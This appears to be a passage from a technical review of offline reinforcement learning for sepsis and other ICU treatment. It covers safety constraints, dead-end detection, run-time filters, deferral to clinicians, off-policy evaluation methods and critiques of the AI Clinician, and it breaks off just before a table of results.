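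Doctors' choices are direct evidence only of what they believe. Benac and colleagues' 2023 paper uses an expert's actions to learn about the dynamics, but it mentions other work that uses similar mathematics to infer the expert's mistaken beliefs about them. When doctors avoid a drug, the reason may be the drug's effects or medical tradition, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

The three approaches also fail differently when doctors are wrong. SPIBB mostly preserves their mistake where records are few, but its model still contains the raw frequencies, so an analyst can notice a promising treatment. ESRL lets strong evidence overturn the default. ITL builds the mistake into its dynamics model, where it affects every later use of the model.

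An ITL model cannot show that current practice is poor, because it constrains each valid treatment to be within $\epsilon$ of the best one. Doctors who use only valid treatments can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the model. With $\epsilon = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit is 100 points on a scale from 200 to 1,200, regardless of what happened to the patients. The constraint thus determines much of the result when that model is used to compare a new policy with the doctors.

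### Small tables and sick patients

ITL needs a table of discrete states that contain everything relevant to the decision. The 36 hypotension states are very coarse. All mean blood pressures below 70 mmHg fall in one group, so a patient at 68 can share a state with one at 40. Doctors may sensibly give nothing to the first and a vasopressor to the second. Both choices then count as valid for the same state, and the closeness constraint forces the two treatments to have nearly equal values, even though they suit different patients. The same problem occurs if doctors respond to something missing from the records.

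Finer states would help, but they make the calculation much larger. The hypotension model has 36 × 4 × 36, or 5,184, transition probabilities. A model the size of ICU-Sepsis has about 12.8 million, and BITL has to find a new best policy at every step of its sampler. The present algorithm took four hours on a 25-cell grid, which suggests it would be too slow for a model that large. Finer states also leave fewer recorded decisions in each state, making it harder to tell whether doctors avoid a treatment or haven't needed it yet.

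Benac and colleagues leave continuous and partly hidden states to future work, and ESRL cannot readily handle continuous states either. SPIBB has a neural version that replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. In a simulated helicopter task, it improved on the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8. This worked because a helicopter's positions and speeds can sensibly be compared by the distance between them. For patients, someone would have to decide how similar two people must be before a doctor's choice for one counts as evidence about the other.

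## Limits on harm, warnings and handing back control

A policy that stays close to what clinicians did repeats their harmful decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked 984,269 recorded time steps of sepsis care against four hazards drawn from expert opinion and the literature. One hazard is giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Clinicians did this in 53.7% of the 29,089 time steps with a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg. Some may have had good reasons, since the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects. But a hospital that wants to rule out a hazard has to specify the limit explicitly, because neither past practice nor the usual reward contains it.

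### Equal averages, unequal harm

Suppose each patient's outcome is scored from 0 to 100. Under a cautious dosing policy, every patient scores 76. Under an aggressive one, 95% of patients score 80, and the other 5% have a stroke and score 0. Both policies average 76, so a planner that maximises expected reward rates them equally. If the successes under aggressive dosing scored 82 instead, the average would rise to 77.9 and the planner would choose that policy, even though 5% of patients would still have a stroke.

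A constrained MDP gives the stroke its own cost, here $c = 1$, and sets a budget $\kappa$ for it:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \kappa$$

Many algorithms solve this by subtracting $\lambda\left[J_c(\pi) - \kappa\right]$ from the reward. During training, they raise the weight $\lambda$ when the policy is over the budget $\kappa$ and lower it when the policy is under. The user sets $\kappa$, the amount of harm to allow, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight that keeps harm to that level.

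With a 2% limit on stroke risk and no discounting, aggressive dosing for everyone breaks the limit because its risk is 5%. Giving it to a random 40% of patients brings the average risk to exactly 2% and averages 76.8 points, which is better than cautious dosing for all. This is the constrained optimum, but it exposes those 40% to a 5% risk of stroke, which the hospital probably didn't intend its limit to allow.

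A constraint on every trajectory, meaning every possible course of treatment, excludes this solution:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le b\right) = 1$$

With $b = 0$, only cautious dosing is allowed. An average budget of zero has the same effect, because costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. A zero budget may be impossible to meet for very sick patients, since some will deteriorate under any treatment. A *chance constraint* is a compromise that requires the first $H$ steps to be free of violations with probability at least $1-\beta$.

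Penalizing each hazardous decision by a fixed amount can reduce their number only slightly. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician after subtracting 30 points for each hazardous decision. The retrained policy made 18,929 such decisions, compared with 20,079 for the original policy and 21,489 for human clinicians. The original policy had a higher estimated value (99.5 against 90) despite making more hazardous decisions, but the two estimates use different rewards.

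Setting a safe limit on doses can be harder than enforcing it. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) points out that a fixed cap ignores differences in tolerance, so a dose under the cap may still kill some patients. Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a policy based only on the patient's present state may make many of them. To limit such changes, the state has to include the previous dose.

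### States from which nobody recovers

Some harm becomes inevitable hours before it happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues want a policy to avoid each treatment in proportion to its risk of leading to death or a dead-end. Let $F(s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads directly to death, and $P_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads to a dead-end. If these add up to at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose the treatment with probability at most $1-\lambda$.

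Nobody has a list of dead-ends, so the rule can't be applied directly. Fatemi and colleagues get around this with a special MDP that has a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. An optimal policy in this MDP minimises the chance of death, so $D(s,a) = -Q^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. Let $D(s')$ be the same quantity for the best treatment in state $s'$. It equals 1 in a dead-end, so the Bellman equation becomes

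$$D(s,a) = F(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + \sum_{\text{other } s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, D(s')$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $D(s,a)$ is at least $F(s,a) + P_D(s,a)$. A policy therefore satisfies the original condition, for every $\lambda$, if it obeys

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - D(s,a)$$

Suppose a drug kills 5% of patients at once and puts another 35% in a dead-end state. The remaining 60% reach states where one patient in ten dies even with the best care. Then $D = 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.46$, and the policy may give the drug at most 54% of the time.

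As a prescribing rule, this is too weak because it allows that drug for about half of the patients even if a harmless alternative exists. It is also too strict, because in a dead-end it caps every treatment at zero, although the doctor still has to do something, if only to relieve pain. The risk estimate is more useful as a warning, which is how Fatemi and colleagues use it.

They tested the method on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. One network estimated $D$, and another estimated the best achievable chance of recovery. A treatment got a red flag if the estimate of $D$ was above 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. They judged a patient's overall condition by the median estimates across all 25 treatments. Among patients who died, more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At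 48 hours before death, 2.7% of these patients were in a flagged condition, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

A low false-positive rate can still mean many false alarms, because most patients survive. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who lived. If the 48-hour rates applied to all of them, the flags would pick out about eight who died and five who lived. Withdrawing treatment from flagged patients could therefore kill people who would have recovered. The 25% threshold is also far from certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use the flags alone to deny treatment. Of the patients who died, 89.3% also had no flags in their first eight hours, so the flags miss most deaths early on.

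A record counted as a death may end when staff disconnect life support or when the patient asks to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues cite clinical notes about a move to comfort care as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but these notes record decisions to stop trying to cure the patient. The networks may have partly learned to predict those decisions.

Fatemi and colleagues also followed 151 patients around their first flag. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments given looked worse than the five safest of the 25. The researchers conclude that better options were available. This is weak evidence, because the same networks ranked the treatments and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably extrapolated to treatments with few records.

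*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies a similar design to drugs that can damage the kidneys. The system warns when a patient's condition crosses a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs. It scored 0.852 for predicting death in intensive care, meaning it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 85% of the time. That supports using it to warn about patients, but advice against a drug needs evidence that the drug causes the harm, rather than the illness it was given to treat.

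### Keeping both states and treatments within the data

Conservative Q-learning discourages unusual treatments, but a series of familiar treatments can still lead to unusual patient conditions. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) limit both in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They fit a tight boundary around the recorded combinations of state and treatment, leaving out only a small share of the records. A classifier called the guardian then outputs $g(s,a) = 1$ outside the boundary and 0 inside.

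The planner works entirely in the learned model and treats $g$ as a second cost with its own budget. If ordinary doses lead a simulated patient into an unfamiliar condition at hour ten, the policy starts to incur this cost and has to change the earlier treatment to stay within budget. Familiar states can still be unsafe, so Yan and colleagues add medical limits. Oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

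Their theory gives a high probability of staying within the recorded region for a set number of steps. It also shows that the policy will meet the real cost limits if the planner tightens the budgets enough to allow for model error. Neither result offers much practical assurance. With one plausible choice of tolerances, the formula for how much data is needed gives 13 records, however many variables describe the patient. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, would give about 15,000, so the published formula may contain an error. The bound on model error can instead require far too much data, because it involves a density over 28 numbers (13 for the state, 13 for the next state and two for the doses). Halving the width over which the model averages similar records multiplies the data needed by $2^{28}$, or about 270 million. The experiments also replaced the classifier and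 density estimate from the main theory with simpler approximations.

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Some of their results are below. The dose-change score measures how sharply the vasopressor dose varies over time.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality | Dose-change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% | 4.34 |
| Medical limits only | almost 0% | not available | 50.5 |
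| Medical limits and guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% | 4.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% | 4.18 |
| Conservative Q-learning and guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% | 3.13 |

The policy with medical limits alone reduced the predicted number of unsafe oxygen and urine readings, but it almost never matched clinicians' decisions and changed doses wildly. An optimiser can exploit a model's errors to satisfy a safety limit, just as it can to raise the reward. Adding the guardian largely removed this behaviour.

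The estimated mortality of 1.38% is 78% lower than the clinicians' figure, but it doesn't come from patients treated under the policy. A policy that disagrees with clinicians on 45% of decisions needs much stronger evidence. The guardian raised the estimated mortality of conservative Q-learning, so it doesn't improve every method on this measure.

### When the records hold no violations

A cost limit is hard to learn from records of careful behaviour. If engineers stop a robot just before every collision, the data contain no crashes, and the last state before each stop looks safe even though a violation was inevitable without intervention. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* proposes PROCO, a method that uses a dynamics model to generate the missing violations.

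In PROCO, a large language model first turns a written description of the danger into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to define "unsafe" broadly, so that states near a violation also count. PROCO checks the program against the safe records and up to 100 unsafe ones. It then runs short rollouts from recorded states, with noise added to the actions, and keeps only the rollouts that reach an unsafe state.

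From these, it learns how dangerous each state is. Let $h(s)$ be positive for an unsafe state and zero or negative for a safe one, and let $\hat{T}(s,a)$ be the set of next states that the ensemble predicts. The danger of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\; \max_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)} \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

This is roughly the worst danger still to come if the policy acts as safely as possible and the ensemble's most pessimistic prediction is correct. PROCO uses the simulated steps only to learn about danger, and it trains the reward estimates and the policy on real records.

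The paper claims that, however wrong the dynamics model is, adding PROCO to a method either leaves the danger estimate for every recorded state at least as high as before or makes it positive, which marks the state as unsafe. A bad model therefore can't make a recorded state look safer than it did without PROCO. But the model can still miss a danger. If every network wrongly predicts that an overdose is harmless, the rollouts contain no violation and the learner gains nothing from them.

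The claim also concerns estimates, not behaviour. On a simulated walking robot, one method's cost rose from 0 to 2.08 when PROCO was added, where anything above 1 counts as unsafe. Overall, though, safety was much better with PROCO. Across 17 simulated tasks with safe-only training data, the existing method FISOR was safe on none by itself and on 15 with PROCO. Its average reward, which measures task performance, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The safety threshold of 1 is also more lenient than the paper's stated goal of zero cost.

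Model error still mattered in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn and longer rollouts made the policies less safe. Hospital dynamics are probably even harder to learn. PROCO could help with a danger that doctors can describe and that the model predicts well, such as blood pressure falling too low on a familiar drug. For a drug that nobody has tried, the simulated harms and benefits would be equally unreliable.

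### Overriding an action at run time

A filter takes the policy's proposed action, checks it against a safety rule and changes it if necessary. The rule can be a list of forbidden doses or a *barrier function* $B(s)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast $B$ may fall. In continuous time, the condition is

$$\dot{B}(s,a) + k\,B(s) \ge 0$$

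where $\dot{B}$ is the rate of change under action $a$ and $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $B$ can fall quickly. At the boundary, it cannot fall at all. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Suppose the lowest acceptable blood pressure is 60 mmHg, so $B$ is the pressure minus 60, and $k = 0.5$ per hour. At 70 mmHg, the pressure may fall by at most 5 mmHg per hour. If it would fall by 8 mmHg per hour without treatment, and each unit of vasopressor reduces that by 2, the patient needs at least 1.5 units. The filter would raise a proposed dose of 1 unit to 1.5 but leave a dose of 2 unchanged. At 62 mmHg, the pressure may fall by only 1 mmHg per hour, so the minimum dose is 3.5 units. If the maximum is 3, no permitted dose is enough and the filter has acted too late. A good barrier therefore has to account for the limits of treatment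 well before the pressure falls that low.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn the barrier from recorded transitions instead of writing it by hand. If $\ell(s)$ is the present margin of safety, the training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\, B(s')\right\}$$

A state therefore gets a low value if it is unsafe now or tends to lead to an unsafe state. Training the barrier does not require a dynamics model, but the filter needs one at run time to predict how each action will change $B$. Tayal and colleagues compared this barrier with one whose training also used the dynamics model. They tested each method for 500 episodes on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle.

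| Use of the dynamics model | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, only at run time | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| Learned model, in training and at run time | 94.64% | 46.40 |
| True dynamics, only at run time | 99.52% | 55.91 |

Using the learned model in training as well as at run time roughly tripled the failure rate, from 1.72% to 5.36%. Tayal and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the model's predictions for actions outside the data. At run time, the filter uses the model to predict only the next step and stays close to the proposed action, so errors accumulate less. This result supports keeping an unreliable model out of training where possible, but it comes from one simple task.

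The method is riskier with patients. Training gives extra weight to the best recorded outcomes, so the barrier reflects good actions rather than average ones. When outcomes are partly random, the best ones may be due to luck. The formal guarantee also assumes an exact barrier and exact dynamics, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

#### A filter that changes a fifth of decisions

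In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) applied a filter in ICU-Sepsis, using four limits based on clinical guidelines. They first trained a policy with those limits as constraints, then added the filter. The violation rate fell from 22.88% to 0.41%, and the filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions.

The filter clearly enforced the rules, but the intervention rate is a bad sign for the policy. Although the policy was trained with the limits and had the lowest violation rate of the methods Zhang and Mi compared, it still broke the limits in more than a fifth of cases. Either the training constraints were too weak, or the treatments it learned to favor conflict with the guidelines. Its survival rate was 78.4%, about the same as the 78% that Choudhary and colleagues report for random treatment in ICU-Sepsis, so there is little sign that it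 learned anything useful about keeping patients alive.

The filter also creates a new policy. If it replaces one decision in five, patients soon reach states the original policy would not have led to, so the learned values no longer describe their treatment. Researchers should include the filter in the model during planning and evaluate the policy and filter together. ICU-Sepsis is a poor test of whether the replacements are harmless, because the effects of rare treatments are hidden in it.

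### Offering several treatments, or none

A *set-valued* policy gives the clinician several acceptable treatments, whereas a system with a filter still gives only one. One version includes every treatment whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best. Another removes a treatment only when the data show that it is worse.

In the three-treatment example, the posterior mean plus or minus one standard deviation gives a range of 0.72 to 0.78 for fluids, 0.69 to 0.97 for the vasopressor and 0.21 to 0.79 for the untried drug. They all overlap, so the second version would offer all three treatments, including the untried drug, because there is too little evidence to rule it out. A safe set therefore also needs a minimum amount of evidence for each treatment. Requiring at least four records would leave fluids and the vasopressor.

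Offering a choice lets the clinician use information the system lacks, such as an allergy or the patient's wishes. But small losses can add up. If each option may be up to 0.5 points worse than the best, a clinician who always picks the worst one could lose 10 points over a long stay with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$. Two treatments that are safe separately can also be dangerous in sequence. Evaluating a set-valued policy therefore means checking both the best and worst sequences of choices it permits.

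When no treatment has enough evidence or meets the limits, the system can *defer*, which means leaving the decision to a clinician without making a recommendation. Deferral reduces harm only if the clinician does better than the system on those cases. Suppose a system makes serious mistakes in 5% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Its overall error rate is 7.5%. Deferring the unusual cases lowers that rate to 5.5% if clinicians make serious mistakes in 10% of them, but raises it to 8% if they do so in 35%.

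The second possibility is realistic because the system learned from clinicians' records, and a condition with few records is often one that doctors rarely see. Doctors can still examine the patient, order a test or call a specialist, which gives them an advantage over the system, but only if they have time. A unit with 20 patients and a decision every four hours makes 120 decisions a day. If the system deferred on 21% of them, the rate at which Zhang and Mi's filter intervened, staff would get about 25 extra requests a day. At ten minutes each, those requests would take more than four hours.

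Some requests would also come when a patient is deteriorating and a decision can't wait. The system then needs a safe default until someone arrives, and continuing the current dose may not be safe. Earlier warnings would give staff more time but also cause more false alarms, which could lead them to ignore the system. A hospital should therefore measure how quickly and how well its staff handle deferred cases before counting deferral as a safeguard.

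## Estimating a policy's value before anyone is treated by it

Before using a learned policy, a hospital needs to know whether patients would do better under it than under their doctors, but its records only contain outcomes under the doctors. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that a different policy produced. Researchers can reweight the recorded patients, learn a value function for the new policy from their records, combine those two methods, or simulate the policy in a dynamics model.

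### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment was more likely under the new policy $\pi$ than under the doctors' policy $\pi_\beta$. For a record with $L$ decisions, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If patient $i$ has weight $w_i$ and total discounted reward $G_i$, the ordinary and weighted estimates from $n$ patients are

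$$\hat{J}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i, \qquad \hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose each patient has a 2% chance of being given a vasopressor, and 6 patients out of 204 receive it and all improve. To evaluate a policy of always giving the drug, each of the 6 gets a weight of $1/0.02 = 50$ and everyone else gets 0. The ordinary importance sampling estimate of the success rate is $6 \times 50/204 = 1.47$, which is impossible. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight, 300, instead of the number of patients, and gives 1. The ordinary estimate is correct on average over many datasets but varies a great deal. The WIS estimate stays within the range of observed results and approaches the true value as the data grow, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient has a positive weight, the WIS estimate is that patient's result.

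Both versions assume that the records include every treatment the new policy would give, that the probabilities of doctors choosing each treatment are correct, and that the state contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Hospitals don't record these probabilities, so researchers estimate them. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) estimates them for sepsis from what doctors did in the 100 most similar recorded situations. Small errors in the estimates multiply with each step of treatment. If doctors choose a treatment 70% of the time and the estimate is 60%, a patient who received it at ten steps in a row gets a weight 4.7 times too large.

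#### How fast the evidence shrinks

Suppose a policy recommends one treatment in each state, and doctors agree with it on 70% of decisions, independently at each step. A ten-step record matches the policy at every step with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$, so 1,000 patients leave about 28 informative records. The other 972 get a weight of zero, even if they differ from the policy at only one step. At a mortality of 5%, the 28 records would contain one or two deaths, and one more or one fewer would change the estimated mortality by 3.6 percentage points.

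The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 28 if 28 patients have equal weights and the rest have a weight of zero. If ten patients have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 100, it is only 1.2, because the eleventh patient determines nearly the whole estimate.

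Agreement of about 70% between a learned policy and clinicians is realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors during surgery that matched 69% of physicians' vasopressor doses. Their test set has 15,835 surgeries with an average of 16 decisions each. If agreement were independent from step to step, the policy would match the physician at every step in only about 40 surgeries, even counting vasopressors alone. The real number is probably higher because the policy can match at every step when a patient never needs the drug, but those cases provide little evidence about how to dose it.

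Adiyeke and colleagues stabilised their estimate by taking logarithms of the weights and applying a softmax, a function that turns numbers into shares adding up to 1. These steps alone reproduce the ordinary weighted importance sampling (WIS) weights, so any extra stability must come from also limiting the range of the weights. That would pull the estimate towards the average result of the physicians' own patients.

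Another common remedy is to soften the policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe giving the recommended treatment a probability such as 0.99 and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the others. In the ten-step example with 25 treatments, this gives all 1,000 patients a positive weight. But if doctors chose the alternative 30% of the time, a patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation once has about a thousandth of the weight of one whose treatment always matched it, so the effective sample size is still about 28.

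*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends reporting the effective sample size with every such estimate. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* considers only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on validation data. A minimum like this excludes policies that can't be evaluated from the data, but it also favours policies close to current practice.

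An estimate can also be badly wrong when the effective sample size is large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half of them die, while 5% of the other 900 die, for an overall mortality of 9.5%. A new policy copies the doctors except that it gives every severely ill patient a drug nobody has ever taken. Those 100 patients get a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. The effective sample size is 900, and the WIS estimate of mortality is 5%, so the policy appears to prevent almost half of all deaths. One warning sign is that the average weight is 0.9, when it should be close to 1.

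### Learning the value of a fixed policy

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) uses each recorded step separately, so it doesn't need whole records that match. It repeatedly fits a new value function to targets computed from the previous one:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \left[r + \gamma\, Q_k(s', \pi(s')) - f(s,a)\right]^2$$

Fitted Q-evaluation works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the next action comes from the policy being evaluated rather than from a search for the best action. The policy's estimated value is the average of $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over starting states.

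FQE can combine evidence from different patients. In the three-treatment example, 150 of 200 patients improved on fluids and all 4 improved on a vasopressor. A policy might give fluids in the first hour and the vasopressor in the second to anyone who has not improved. Even if no recorded patient received the vasopressor after fluids had failed, FQE estimates the chance of improving within two hours as $0.75 + 0.25 \times 1.00 = 1.00$.

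That estimate relies on four patients and assumes that people who did not respond to fluids would respond to the vasopressor as well as those four did. If only half of them respond to it, the true value is 0.875. WIS would also give 1.00, but with less justification, because it would discard everyone who did not improve on fluids, since none of them later received the vasopressor.

If the policy chooses an untried treatment, FQE's estimate of that treatment's value is a guess, and repeated updates can magnify the error just as they do in training. A network that can't represent the true values adds another error, which more data won't remove. FQE is still much safer than reading the policy's value from the $Q$ function that the learner optimised. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found that, in a stroke registry, such readings were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's estimates.

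### Correcting a value estimate with the records

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from fitted values and corrects them using what happened to each patient. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$. Working backwards from the end of a record, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{V}^{\pi}(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma\,\hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

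The term in brackets is the difference between the observed result and the prediction. Suppose the fitted success rate for the vasopressor is 0.8, but 3 of the 4 patients who received it improved. For a policy that gives it to everyone, each of those 4 has a ratio of 51. The average correction over all 204 patients is $51 \times (3 \times 0.2 - 0.8)/204 = -0.05$, so the estimate is 0.75, the same as the raw success rate.

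If the records cover the policy's treatments, the estimate is right on average when either the ratios or the fitted values are correct. It also uses more of the data than importance sampling does. In the ten-step example, a patient whose treatment first differs from the policy's at step six still helps correct the values for the first five steps. But patients' treatments match the policy's for only 2.3 steps on average before the first difference, so the estimate for later steps depends mostly on the fitted values. Large ratios can still make the estimate unstable, though a weighted version reduces this by normalising them.

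*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports WIS, FQE, weighted doubly robust estimates and simulated rollouts together, because each has a different balance of bias and variance. Agreement between them is reassuring, but the four estimates aren't independent, because the doubly robust estimate uses the FQE values and the importance ratios, and all four methods use the same patients and the same state definition.

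### Why a policy should not be tested in its own model

Model-based evaluation fits a dynamics model, runs the policy in it and averages the total rewards. It can simulate sequences of events that no patient experienced, but its accuracy depends on the model's accuracy at every step. Researchers also have to choose when to end each simulated episode. Tang and Wiens mention the typical length of recorded episodes as one guide, and warn that a better policy may produce shorter or longer ones. In the low-threshold version of ICU-Sepsis, the best policy's stays were nearly twice as long as the recorded ones, so stopping at the typical recorded length would have cut off many simulated patients before their outcome.

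Evaluating a policy with the same model that produced it is circular. In the ten-treatment example, the planner chose a treatment because all four patients who received it had recovered. Evaluating that choice in the same model gives a success rate of 100%, because the result depends on the same lucky records.

A second model fitted to four new patients per treatment would, on average, estimate the chosen treatment's success rate at its true value of 75%. The standard error would be about 22 percentage points, so a useful test needs many more patients. Separate data also don't remove errors that both models share, such as a wrong assumption about doses that nobody received.

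The training and test data can also be prepared with the same fault. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes research led by Shengpu Tang on a common way of arranging sepsis records that slightly misaligns time, so that a learner sometimes uses a later event to predict an earlier one. Testing on data with the same misalignment doesn't reveal the problem. Tang's team found the mistake in the large majority of sepsis papers over the past decade, including their own. In their simulations, a policy trained on misaligned data didn't change mortality, but correcting the alignment reduced mortality by 8–10%. In another simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that evaluation on similarly prepared records also failed to reveal fragile policies.

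### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They divided MIMIC-III records into four-hour blocks, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 clusters and added one state each for survival and death. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as in ICU-Sepsis. They estimated the transition matrix by counting, left out rarely used treatments, and rewarded survival at 90 days. They then solved the resulting MDP to get one recommended treatment per state.

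They repeated this to produce 500 candidate policies, chose one by its WIS estimate, and tested it on a separate database from other hospitals. They reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than the clinicians', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

The separate database matters because choosing the highest of 500 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. If all 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 6 points too high. Evaluating the chosen policy again on new patients removes this selection effect, but doesn't correct a bias that affects both databases.

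The mortality comparison is weaker evidence. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die and whose doses are far from any moderate recommendation. A rule that recommended the same moderate dose to everyone could therefore show low mortality among patients whose doctors gave that dose. Adiyeke and colleagues report a similar pattern for kidney injury after surgery, and the same objection applies.

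Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. They pointed out that importance sampling uses only the parts of records where the policy and the clinicians agree. Komorowski and colleagues accepted this description in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and argued that little can be inferred where the policy and the clinicians disagree, whichever was right. They also said there was no sign that the policy favoured the least sick patients or relied on impossible recoveries, and repeated their original warning that weighted importance sampling and its confidence interval may be biased.

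The reply is correct about disagreement, but that point weakens the claim that the policy is better than clinicians. A policy can outperform clinicians only by treating some patients differently, and if it makes one recommendation per state, evidence is lacking for those differences. Finding no sign of a bias towards healthier patients also doesn't show that the weighted patients were as ill as the rest.

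Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues raised the broader problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), using sepsis as their example. They warned that evaluating a policy with one fixed choice per state discards every record in which any treatment differed from the policy's choice. Their later *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) asks whether the learner had the information doctors used, how large the effective sample is, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Komorowski, one of the system's developers, co-authored the guidelines.

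The 2018 study showed that a plausible sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, could get a high estimated value in two databases, but it did not establish that patients would live longer under that policy. Choudhary and colleagues' work on ICU-Sepsis gives a specific reason for doubt, because a model with the AI Clinician's threshold for rare treatments produced an implausible 96% survival rate.

### Choosing policies when the estimators disagree

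An estimator can be useful for choosing a policy even if its values are wrong. If it overrates every candidate by ten points, it still ranks them correctly. Tang and Wiens tested this in a sepsis simulator, where they could find each policy's true value by running it. FQE consistently gave the best ranking, but it requires fitting a new value function for every candidate, whereas WIS can reuse a single estimate of the doctors' policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest discarding poor candidates with a method that needs less computation, then choosing among the rest with a more accurate one, such as FQE.

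This is good evidence for using FQE to choose among similar policies in a problem like the simulator. It is weaker evidence for using FQE to judge whether the chosen policy is better than the doctors, because that requires an accurate value estimate, not just a correct ranking. Hospital records also lack the simulator's clear definition of a patient's state.

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on MIMIC-III sepsis data. The algorithms' apparent performance varied considerably with the evaluation method and the MDP design, including the reward. Policies that chose treatments at random sometimes scored higher than learned ones. The paper also notes that many earlier studies had not compared learned policies with such simple baselines.

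If a random policy scores high, the learned policy may be bad or the estimator may be producing a misleading score. Suppose the random policy chooses each of 25 treatments with probability 0.04. A patient whose doctor had a 1% chance of giving the recorded treatment gets a ratio of 4 for that step, and five such steps multiply to a weight of 1,024. A few unusual patients who survived can then determine the random policy's estimated value. Comparing the learned policy with a random one is therefore a useful check on the whole evaluation. Adiyeke and colleagues found that their learned policy scored higher than both a random policy and one that gives no drugs.

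Estimators can also disagree about the doctors. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report these values on held-out patients:

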